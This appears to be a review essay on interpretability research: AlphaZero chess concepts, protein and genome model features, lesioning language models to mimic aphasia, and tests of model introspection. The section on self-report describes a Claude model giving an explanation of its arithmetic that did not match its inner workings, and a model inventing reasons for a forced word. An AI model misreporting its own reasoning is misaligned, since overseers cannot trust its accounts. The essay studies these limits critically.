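A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. GPT-4 did badly on analogies between strings of letters in an altered alphabet, which some researchers took as evidence that it could not reason by analogy. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) reports that it did about as well as people once it could use computer code to find each letter's position in the alphabet, so the obstacle had been counting. Similarly, Ku and colleagues found that models chose almost perfectly between gambles if they reasoned step by step first, but otherwise chose erratically and sometimes ignored the probabilities.

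If a model reliably changes its answer when the only change to the story is that John watches the cat move, then information about what John saw must be reaching the model's output. Unlike a probe, a controlled behavioral test shows that the model uses this information, but it doesn't show where the information is, what form it takes or how the model combines it with the rest of the story. The test also rules out any mechanism that would give the same answer to both stories, but it can't distinguish between mechanisms whose answers match on every story the researchers tried.

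This last difficulty also affects evidence from inside the model. *How cognitive science can contribute to AI* reports that a simplified version of a network, built to interpret it, can behave like the original on familiar inputs but differ systematically on unfamiliar ones. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that claims about a model's internal representations therefore need demanding behavioral tests in varied settings. For example, researchers who believe they have found the units that track John's beliefs should use those units to predict the model's answer to the version of the story with glass containers before running it.

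## Biologists and chess players read models of their own fields, 2022–2026

From 2022 on, researchers tested what they found inside models of chess, proteins and DNA against known facts about those subjects, and with the help of experts. A short program can determine whether a chess position contains a check, and biologists have recorded which parts of many thousands of proteins bind metal or carry out a reaction. A researcher who thinks that a feature in a language model stands for sarcasm can't look up whether that is right, because nobody has marked every sarcastic sentence in the model's text.

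### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. A search procedure then uses these to explore possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) asked whether the network had nevertheless arrived at human ideas about chess. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, was a co-author.

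The researchers defined a concept as a formula that turns a position into a number, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of the formulas came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with human knowledge written into it, and the researchers wrote 116 more. For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training. The probes at layer zero, which is the raw position, and at step zero, when the network's weights are random, served as controls.

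Many concepts were hard to read from any layer until about training step 32,000 of a million. After that step, the probes' accuracy rose quickly across the first layers and typically leveled off by the tenth of 20.

To relate concepts to the network's output, the researchers predicted its forecast from the difference in the number of each type of piece:

forecast ≈ tanh(w₁ × pawns + w₂ × knights + …)

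The function tanh keeps the result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). If a pawn had a weight of 0.1 and a knight 0.3, the forecast for a player with an extra knight but two fewer pawns would be tanh(0.1), or about 0.1. By step 128,000, the fitted weights were close to the relative piece values that beginners learn. Piece values mattered early in training, while king safety and mobility became important only from about step 32,000. These findings are correlational, since the researchers did not change the activations to see whether the forecast would change too.

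Before seeing these results, Kramnik studied games between versions of AlphaZero saved at different points in training. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 of its games against the one from step 16,000, which in his view valued pieces only crudely. The version from step 64,000 beat the one from step 32,000 in 79 games and lost one, and he thought the main difference was in king safety. The order he described, with piece values improving before king safety, matches the one from the fitted weights.

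Knowledge of chess also helped the researchers interpret the probes' errors. In 12 positions, the probe for Stockfish's overall score was far too favorable to White, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured. The network seems to account for the coming capture, whereas Stockfish handles that in its search.

AlphaZero's opening play developed differently from that of humans. It began training with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely and came to favor fewer of them, while players in the earliest recorded human games overwhelmingly preferred one move and their successors varied more over the centuries. In a famous opening where many experts consider two replies equally good, two training runs came to prefer one reply and two the other, each choosing its preferred reply with a probability of at least 85%.

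### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Most of what McGrath and colleagues found in the later layers with a label-free method remained unexplained. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for ideas that people lacked.

They started from AlphaZero's search, which compares many continuations before choosing a move. For each concept, they looked for a direction in the activations that scored the preferred continuation higher than worse ones and involved as few units as possible. Suppose a layer has two units. Over two moves, their activations are (1, 2) and (2, 3) in the preferred continuation, and (1, 1) and (2, 1) in a worse one. The direction (0, 1), which uses only the second unit, gives scores of 2 and 3 for the preferred continuation and 1 and 1 for the worse one, so it is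 a candidate. They used other positions where the same direction separates good continuations from bad ones as puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they found an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than a fifth of a concept's puzzles, and checked whether training it on some of the puzzles improved its play on the others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Next, they kept only the directions that they could reconstruct better from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in grandmasters' games, which eliminated 27.1% of the remainder. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

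Four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles, then tried puzzles for three or four concepts each. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, without any names or explanations for the concepts, and tried new puzzles for the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
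| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoking a pawn move, and then retreated to that square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterward.

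The evidence for learning is weaker than the totals suggest. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. With that average, and each concept counted as one observation, the standard error would be at least 0.3. The study also had no comparison group of players who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters may only have learned to look for stranger moves, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

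### From an activation to a protein database

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting which amino acid is missing from a chain. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of one such model, ESM-2, turning the 320 units in each layer into 10,240 features. They compared the features with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed information about proteins. The study depended on the work of the database's curators, who took no part in it.

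One feature, number 7653, is active at two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are regions of certain proteins that cut and rejoin DNA. The test proteins contained 45 of these regions. Every activation fell inside one, so the feature's precision, the share of its activations that are correct, was 1. But each region is hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall, the share of the marked amino acids that it found, was only 0.011. The usual way to combine the two is

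F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which gives about 0.02 and makes a very reliable detector look useless. Simon and Zou therefore counted the share of regions in which the feature was active at least once. It was active in all 45, which raises both its recall and its F1 to 1.

They matched features to annotations on 25,000 proteins and checked the matches on another 25,000, requiring an F1 above 0.5 both times. Up to 2,548 features in a layer passed, compared with at most 46 units. There are 32 times as many features as units, so the proportions were closer. In the best layers, about 25% of features and 14% of units had a match. The features covered 143 kinds of annotation and the units covered 15, although having more features also gives more chances of a match.

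The control with shuffled weights is more convincing. Autoencoders trained on the shuffled copy of ESM-2 still produced hundreds of features for particular amino acids, which are visible in the input, but none that matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The Swiss-Prot annotations thus distinguished a trained model from a random one, which automated interpretability scores had often failed to do for text models.

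A match between a feature and an annotation doesn't show that the model uses the feature, just as a successful probe doesn't. Simon and Zou therefore tested whether the model used its features in a simple case. Proteins like collagen have the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three features followed this pattern. When the researchers strengthened those features at one glycine, the model gave glycine a higher probability three positions later. Strengthening features that merely detect glycine had an effect only at the position where the researchers intervened.

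### When the database is wrong

Feature 939 is active at one amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern involved in binding metal. All but one of the proteins that activated it strongly had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Swiss-Prot was evidently missing the label for the exception, since the surrounding region closely resembled the labeled ones and InterPro, another database, lists a Nudix motif for that protein. The usual scoring would count this missing label as an error by the feature. InterPro confirms only that the motif is somewhere in the protein, so its exact position is inferred from the resemblance, and nobody tested it in a laboratory.

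Researchers have since applied the same method to DNA. The Arc Institute trained its model Evo 2 on genomes from all domains of life. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports features including ones for the boundaries between coding and noncoding stretches of genes and for viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. The interpretability company Goodfire worked with Arc's scientists to train the autoencoder and, according to its report *Interpreting Evo 2*, compared many of the features with established biological concepts. A later benchmark, *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, found autoencoder features more interpretable than Evo 2's raw activations for 42 of the 55 concepts tested.

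### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

The company Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA, including fragments that dead cells release into the blood. With an added classifier, Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026), which makes the most ambitious claim so far, describes the search for the signal behind this detection.

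Probes on the model's last layer could predict both the length of a DNA fragment and its methylation (chemical marks on the DNA). Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each feature contributed to the Alzheimer's diagnosis. Nine features, all of which tracked fragment length, accounted for most of the classifier's performance. Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

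Goodfire then tested fragment length without Pleiades. It calculated seven measures of length in 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that proved useful in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the training data. The main dataset came from an Oxford University study of 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. The test group was 25 people from a separate cohort. The results are AUROCs, the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen person without the disease, so 0.5 is chance:

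| Measures used | AUROC in the test group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length therefore predicted the diagnosis better than chance in a second group of people. The intervals overlap so much that fragment length's advantage over methylation is uncertain. The combined classifier scored 0.51 on data from people with Parkinson's disease. This suggests that the signal isn't common to all brain diseases, though the classifier could also have failed because the samples were handled differently.

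Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering such a model. But the report itself says that fragment length might reflect the disease or some confounder, that establishing a mechanism would take experiments, and that tests on larger groups are under way. The validation so far is Goodfire's own, and Prima Mente is Goodfire's customer. "Candidate biomarker" would be a fairer description. Interpretability did help researchers choose what to test, because they already used fragment length to detect cancer but had not systematically tried it for Alzheimer's.

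### Finding only what experts already know

Comparing a model's features with a database can confirm only biology that someone has already annotated. Fewer than 20% of InterPLM's features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, and the rest may be meaningless or may represent biology that nobody has annotated. The databases are incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading catalog of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries as of 2025.

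Chess provides some evidence that human concepts miss a lot of what happens inside a model. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper layers. A researcher who looked only for known concepts would learn least about the layers closest to the model's choice of move.

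The grandmaster study partly answers this. Its concepts had no names, and the researchers admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common. They could still test a concept by whether studying some examples helped a player with others. Researchers can therefore check a feature this way before anyone can describe it, but because the study had no comparison group, it's unclear how much the players learned about each concept.

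In biology, an unfamiliar feature has to be tested by experiment. A September 2026 study of nanobodies (small antibodies), *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, found features for amino acids known to help the molecules withstand heat, and others for amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. The features that match known amino acids make the method more credible, but the new ones are still unconfirmed. Interpreting the features still relied heavily on manual analysis by experts.

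### What carries over to chatbots

Researchers can also check a chatbot's features for chess, chemistry and grammar against existing records, using held-out examples and a random network for comparison. They can't do this for a feature that supposedly stands for honesty or an intention to deceive. People could label examples, but they would have to judge the model's intentions from its words, whereas Swiss-Prot's protein labels don't depend on anyone's interpretation of ESM-2.

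The teaching method might carry over better to language models. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a LessWrong post, connects the chess study with research on monitoring language models, and cites Collin Burns's argument that methods that don't need labels should scale to systems that surpass people. The grandmasters' scores measured how often they chose AlphaZero's move. Researchers could run a similar test with a chatbot by showing people prompts that strongly activate a feature, along with the model's replies, and checking whether those people predict its replies to new prompts better than people who saw random examples.

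Success would show that the feature corresponds to a pattern in the model's behavior that people can learn, but not that the behavior is good. AlphaZero's moves are a reasonable standard for chess players because it reliably beats them, but people who learned to predict a chatbot might only have learned its mistakes.

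## Language areas, lesions and binding tested inside transformers, 2024–2026

Neurologists have long inferred what parts of the brain do from aphasias, the language problems caused by a stroke or other brain damage. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups applied this approach to transformers. Some looked for a counterpart of the brain's language areas, using a test that neuroscientists give people in scanners. Others damaged a model and gave it the same tests that stroke patients take. Plaut and Shallice had trained their networks to imitate reading, but nobody had designed these transformers to resemble a patient.

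### The language localizer

The areas that process language are in slightly different places in different people, so neuroscientists locate them separately in each person. They use a localizer, a standard comparison of brain responses to two conditions. In an fMRI scanner, the person reads sentences, such as "THE DOG CHASED THE CAT", and lists of nonwords, such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND", which look similar but have no meaning. The voxels that respond more strongly to the sentences make up that person's language network, which is mostly in frontal and temporal areas of the left hemisphere.

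The brain's language network responds to grammar and word meaning, but only weakly to arithmetic or music. People with damage confined to this network have serious trouble with language but can often still calculate, reason and work out what others believe. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) uses the network to define formal linguistic competence, which includes grammar and word forms. Functional competence, the ability to use language to get things done, also requires reasoning and knowledge of the world. Not all neuroscientists accept this division. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) cites critics who think the case for it relies too heavily on fMRI.

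### The same contrast in a language model

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonwords, each 12 items long, through 18 models. They recorded every unit at the output of every layer and ranked the units by

t = (average for sentences − average for nonwords) / standard error of the difference

Suppose one unit averages 0.6 for sentences and 0.4 for nonwords, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both conditions. Its t-value is 4.4. Another unit averages 5 and 4, with a standard deviation of 10 in both conditions, so its t-value is 1.1. The first unit has the smaller difference but ranks higher because its responses vary much less.

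In ten of the models, the researchers switched off between 0.125% and 1% of the units, starting with the highest-ranked. As a control, they switched off the same number of units chosen at random, and averaged the results of three such draws. These are some models' average scores on three sets of language tests, one of which was BLiMP:

| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% off | Top 1% off | Random 1% off |
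|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 69.7% | 45.4% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 77.7% | 54.9% | 41.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 75.8% | 69.3% | 36.9% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.1% | 75.4% | 55.9% | 76.1% |
| GPT2-XL | 71.0% | 68.9% | 58.0% | 68.8% |

Turning off just 46 units (0.125%) in Gemma-2B reduced its BLiMP score from 81% to 56%, not far above chance. Turning off the same proportion hardly affected Llama 3.1 8B. With 1% of its language units turned off, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

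Like the human language network, the selected units also responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to sentences. They predicted brain recordings better than random units did, but only when the researchers used a small share of the units. At 1%, the difference was no longer significant.

People with damaged language areas can still do sums, which is important evidence that these areas are specific to language. Models can't be tested in the same way, because a model without its language units can't understand the question. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that this problem affects every task they could give the model. Their ablations therefore show that language depends on these units, but not that the units serve only language.

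### Reasoning and theory of mind

The researchers also borrowed localizers for two other brain networks. The first network is active during many kinds of demanding tasks, and its localizer compares hard sums, such as 151 + 192, with easy ones, such as 7 + 15. The second is active when people think about what others believe, and its localizer compares ten false-belief stories with ten stories in which a photograph or written record is out of date.

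These localizers worked much less well. Switching off the top 1% of units caused the expected reasoning deficit in three of ten models and the expected theory-of-mind deficit in four of ten. In Qwen2.5-3B, switching off the top units lowered the theory-of-mind score from 70.6% to 66.8%, while switching off random units lowered it to 53.5%.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, using 16 models of up to 90 billion weights and adding a comparison with the units least active during each task. Removing the most active units did no more damage than removing random ones, and on a mathematics test, removing the least active units did more damage than either. Units from the arithmetic localizer mattered more for theory of mind than units from the theory-of-mind localizer. Jamaa and colleagues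 suggest that the sets of examples may have been too narrow, but the results also show that a task need not depend on the units that respond most strongly during it.

### What zeroing a unit does to the rest

The language result is much stronger, but Hanna and colleagues doubt that it reveals a language network. A few outlier units in a transformer have values up to 20 times as large as those of other units in their layer, and even rounding these values can ruin the model. If the localizer selected such units, setting them to zero might ruin the model regardless of their role in language.

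Suppose a layer has 100 units, 99 with an activation of 1 and one with an activation of 40. Many transformers divide a layer's activations by their root mean square, a measure of their typical size, before passing them on. Here the root mean square is 4.1. Setting the large unit to zero lowers it to 1.0, so the values from the other 99 units are about four times as large as usual when they reach the next layer. That layer may never have received such values in training.

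The objection is weaker at explaining why the localizer would select outliers. Hanna and colleagues say that outliers are likely to be selected because their activations are large, but size alone does not raise the t-statistic, because multiplying a unit's activations by 20 multiplies both the mean difference and its standard error by 20. An outlier would also have to respond consistently more to sentences. Some may do so, and a random 1% of units would usually miss any particular outlier, so the random control doesn't rule out the objection. A better control would remove other units with similarly large activations, or set the language units to their average activations.

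### From errors to brain damage

*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) proposes using stroke patients as an outside standard for interpretability. The researchers' database at the University of South Carolina covers 410 people with long-term aphasia. The analyses used only those with usable brain scans and transcribed answers, which left 214 people for a picture-naming test and 184 for a sentence-completion test.

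The first step used only the patients' data. A patient shown a picture of a sheep might say "goat" (a semantic error) or "sheeb" (a phonemic error), or say nothing. For each of 24 brain regions, the researchers fitted a formula that uses the proportion of each type of error a patient made to predict how much of the region the stroke damaged. When tested on patients left out of the fitting, the formulas explained at most 26% of the variation in damage for picture naming and 21% for sentence completion.

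Next they damaged LLaVA 1.6, a model that combines an image encoder with a language model of 13 billion weights, by adding random noise to some of the weights in one layer at a time. They gave the damaged model the patients' tests and sorted its errors into the same categories. They then entered its error proportions into the human formulas, which predicted the brain lesion that a stroke patient with those errors would have.

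To check a predicted lesion, they found the five patients whose errors were most like the model's and averaged those patients' real lesions. The predicted lesion matched this average better than it matched the lesions of randomly chosen patients in 67.1% of 1,987 naming conditions and 68.3% of 2,228 sentence-completion conditions, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The median gain in correlation was small, at 0.07 for naming and 0.08 for sentence completion.

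This is weaker evidence about the model than it may seem, because the formulas use only the proportions of errors. Suppose one formula predicts damage of 10% plus 0.8 times the percentage of semantic errors. If 25% of the answers are semantic errors, it predicts 30% damage, whether the answers came from a patient, came from a model with damage to layer 5 or layer 30, or were made up. The researchers had also fitted the formulas to the same patients they used for the check. Any set of proportions that resembles a patient's would therefore tend to pass, and the researchers did not test made-up ones for comparison.

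The study does show that damaged models make some mixtures of errors that resemble patients' mixtures. It does not show that a layer of the model corresponds to a region of the brain. Models that made mostly semantic errors had predicted lesions in a different pathway from those that made mostly phonemic errors, but Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge that the human data may have produced this pattern. (Fridriksson and one co-author have stakes in companies that hold patents on the method.)

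### Whether the same pictures are hard

Much of the same group tried to imitate individual patients in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026). They tested 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units and noise strength on LLaVA, each with 50 random draws. For 79.5% of 278 patients, at least one combination matched the patient's proportions in all seven response categories. A search this large will produce some matches by luck, though the researchers report that the matches exceeded those from simulated baselines. Restricting the damage to units that a naming localizer had picked out barely changed the quality of the matches, so this work offers little support for a specialized set of naming units.

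A model could also match a patient's proportions of error types but fail on different pictures. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, therefore compared LLaVA with 88 patients on each of 175 pictures. LLaVA chooses between words but never assembles a word from its sounds. The researchers predicted that the model would make semantic errors on the same pictures as patients, but expected no such agreement for formal errors, such as "mat" for "cat", or for neologisms, which are invented words unlike the right one.

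Six of the eight response categories, including correct answers, showed agreement, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The correlations for formal errors and neologisms were 0.11 and 0.08, neither significant. This agreement is better evidence than matching proportions, because the prediction could easily have failed. It is slightly weaker support than six out of eight suggests, because the researchers had made no firm prediction for two of the six categories that agreed, one of which consists of nonwords that sound like the right answer.

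They chose noise over zeroing because, they argued, noise preserves the statistical structure of the activations. But they multiplied each affected weight by 1 plus a random number with a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2, which is strong enough noise to reverse the sign of 18% to 31% of those weights. Such damage could also produce activations that never occur in normal use.

### Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia in attention heads

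People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and with broken grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. Some researchers have tried to reproduce such types of aphasia in language models, as in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026).

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) found that damaged models produced every symptom of aphasia they scored, but in mixtures largely unlike those of patients. They set weights to zero in five models with about a billion weights each and scored more than 112,000 outputs for symptoms such as repetition and unclear meaning. They scored 6,000 texts from people with and without aphasia in the same way. Some lesions resembled one type of aphasia more than another, but a lesion's closest match, such as Broca's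 aphasia, can still be a poor one. Setting the weights to their averages gave similar results, so the choice of zero does not explain the findings. Roll and colleagues still treat a lesion as a stress test, not as proof of what a component normally does.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) deals with the practical problem that damaged models often produce gibberish. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish between healthy speech, several types of aphasia and garbled model output. They then asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

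To imitate Broca's aphasia, the researchers switched off each attention head separately and ranked the heads by how Broca-like the classifier judged the resulting answer. They then switched off more and more heads in that order until the classifier gave Broca's aphasia a probability above 50%, and restored any heads that weren't needed for this. They ran the same search for Wernicke's aphasia and for aphasia in general. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. With 101 of its heads switched off, Llama 2 13B began its Cinderella story with "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

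They also tried steering. They ran transcripts from patients and from healthy speakers through the models, and subtracted the average activations for the healthy speakers from those for the patients. Adding the resulting direction to an intact model's activations made its output resemble the patients' speech.

The researchers conclude that they isolated language functions in circuits and directions, but that these overlap heavily. The evidence for overlap is stronger than the evidence for isolation. Within the same model and task, a median of 54% of the attention heads in the smaller of the Broca and Wernicke lesions were also in the larger one, three times as many as expected by chance. The two steering directions were also very similar, with a median cosine similarity between 0.79 and 0.90 in every model and task.

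The word "isolated" is harder to justify. On other prompts, the damaged models still produced poor language, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. The search had found heads whose removal made one particular answer look Broca-like, which doesn't show that those heads are responsible for grammar. Steering worked better on new prompts. Excluding gibberish, at least one of two experts recognized the intended type in 65% of the Broca answers and 63% of the Wernicke answers. But because the steering directions came from patients' transcripts, they may make a model imitate aphasic speech without removing any ability.

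### Does overlap rule out a language area?

The October study is compatible with AlKhamissi and colleagues' finding that language depends on a small group of units. They compared language with meaningless strings, whereas the October study compared two disorders within language. The human language network handles both grammar and word meaning, so a model with a single network of that kind could well show heavy overlap between Broca-like and Wernicke-like lesions. The overlap is evidence against separate areas for grammar and meaning, but not against a single language area.

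A language area would also have to be separate from whatever handles other abilities. In the October study, successful lesions typically reduced the probability of the right answer on questions about history and general facts to about 41% of its previous level. But these questions were in English too, so the models may have had trouble understanding them.

Hanna and colleagues avoided this difficulty by comparing the circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks tested formal competence (such as subject–verb agreement) and five tested functional competence (such as naming a country's capital). They found the circuits by patching in activations from altered prompts instead of zeros, and required each circuit to preserve at least 85% of the model's performance. If a model has a language area, the circuits for formal tasks should share many connections.

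They measured overlap as the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The median was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. Two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 26 connections in the first case and about 20 in the second, so there was little sign of a common area for formal tasks.

But the circuits for formal tasks could perform other formal tasks better than functional ones, which suggests they have something in common. Counting shared connections can miss this if a model has several routes that do the same job.

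The answer also depends on how a researcher measures importance. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for units that serve Chinese or English in 17 models. Removing the Chinese units harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but the result for English was unreliable. The choice of measure also changed which language appeared localized and how clearly. The paper concluded only that most models have some language-specific structure.

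### The binding problem

Psychologists also study the errors an intact system makes to learn how it is organized. Suppose someone glances at a red square and a blue circle. If the brain registered only the colors and shapes, it would record "red, blue, square, circle", the same as for a red circle and a blue square. Working out which features belong together is called the binding problem. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of "boys chase dogs" and "dogs chase boys" raises the same problem in language.

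People can avoid confusion by attending to one object at a time. If they have to take in several at once, they sometimes report combinations that weren't there, such as a red circle. The theory also predicts which searches will be hard. Finding a red shape among green ones is easy because red is present only if the target is. Finding a red square among red circles and blue squares is harder because the picture contains red things and squares even without the target.

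Ku and colleagues describe how Declan Campbell, Taylor Webb and colleagues used this theory in 2024 to predict the errors of vision-language models, which take in both images and text. The models were very accurate at finding an object with a unique feature. When the target was defined by a combination of features, they did worse as the number of other objects grew. They also mixed up features when describing scenes with several objects, more often when the features were more likely to interfere with one another.

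The link with interference is more informative than the drop in performance on crowded pictures, which any model might show, if only because the objects are smaller. The link suggests that the models represent color and shape separately and process several objects at once. Behavior alone isn't enough to tell whether the confusion arises in the image encoder or in the language model. The models from 2024 are also out of date, but researchers can still use the theory to make a hard test, by filling a picture with objects that share features.

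### Attention heads that handle symbols

A model also needs a form of binding to follow an abstract rule. Given "la li la, du ki du, no mi", it should continue with "no", because the third syllable in each group repeats the first. It can't copy "no" from the earlier groups, since neither contains it.

In 2025 Yukang Yang, Campbell, Webb and colleagues reported that language models solve such problems in three steps, with different attention heads carrying out each step. Heads in early layers represent each syllable by its role in the pattern, such as A for the first and third syllables and B for the second. Heads in middle layers use the earlier groups to predict that the next role is A. Heads in later layers then retrieve "no", the syllable with that role in the current group.

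The researchers used activation patching to test these steps. Patched activations come from a real prompt, so they are less likely than zeros to cause damage unrelated to the task, although mixing activations from two runs may still produce an unusual state. The result is a partial answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the model keeps roles separate from the syllables that fill them, even though nobody built symbols into it. However, rules about meaningless syllables are much simpler than ordinary reasoning, and a model might handle the two quite differently.

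## Self-report and emotion studied from the inside, 2025–2026

Psychologists can also ask people what is going on in their minds, but they have long distrusted the answers. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often misreport the causes of their own behavior. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, they praised its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, rather than observing the actual one.

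Language models can also misdescribe how they reached an answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59 and found several mechanisms working together, including one for sums near 92. According to Scientific American, when asked how it had solved a sum, Claude gave a textbook explanation that did not match its inner workings.

Such failures don't show that a model can never report its internal states, since people presumably can report some of theirs. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes disagreement about introspection even in people. Some philosophers and psychologists think it is closely related to consciousness, others consider it an elaborate illusion, and they have trouble even defining it. Models are easier to study in one respect, because a researcher can put a known state into a model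 and check whether the model reports it.

### Injecting a concept

Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher with a doctorate in theoretical neuroscience, did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). To represent the concept of bread, he gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded a layer's activations just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for other words. If a layer has three units, with activations of (3, 1, 2) for "bread" and an average of (1, 1, 3) for the other words, the concept vector is (2, 0, −1). Injecting the vector, which is a form of steering, means adding a multiple of it to the layer's activations while the model reads a question and answers it. At a strength of 2, the researcher adds (4, 0, −2).

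The researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. Without an injection, Anthropic's publicly released models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is far below 20%.

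Asking about detection first matters because if the question were only "What are you thinking about?", an injected vector for "love" could produce the answer "I am thinking about love" just by making the word "love" more likely. That would be ordinary steering, which doesn't require the model to detect anything about its own state. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before it mentioned the concept.

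Lindsey also tested whether the vectors make a model say yes to everything. He injected them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the models did not say yes more often. He then tested whether a model says yes because this gives it an opening to talk about a concept such as bread. When he invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, Opus 4.1 still reported an injection on 18% of 50 trials.

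But the result depended heavily on the prompt. When the question was just "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested introspection. The ability also seems to depend on the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, since models without that training often reported injections that hadn't happened, and reported them no more often when one had.

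In another experiment, Lindsey forced a model to reply "bread" to an unrelated sentence and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. If he injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the forced reply, the model more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it, similar to the reasons the shoppers gave. Injecting the vector after the reply did not have a similar effect. This is good evidence that the model's answer depended on its earlier activations as well as the visible text.

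### Noticing without knowing what

The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald repeated the main experiment on two large open models, with 821 concepts. These are the main results of Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*:

| Measure | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection, depending on the layer | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
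| Also named the right concept | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |
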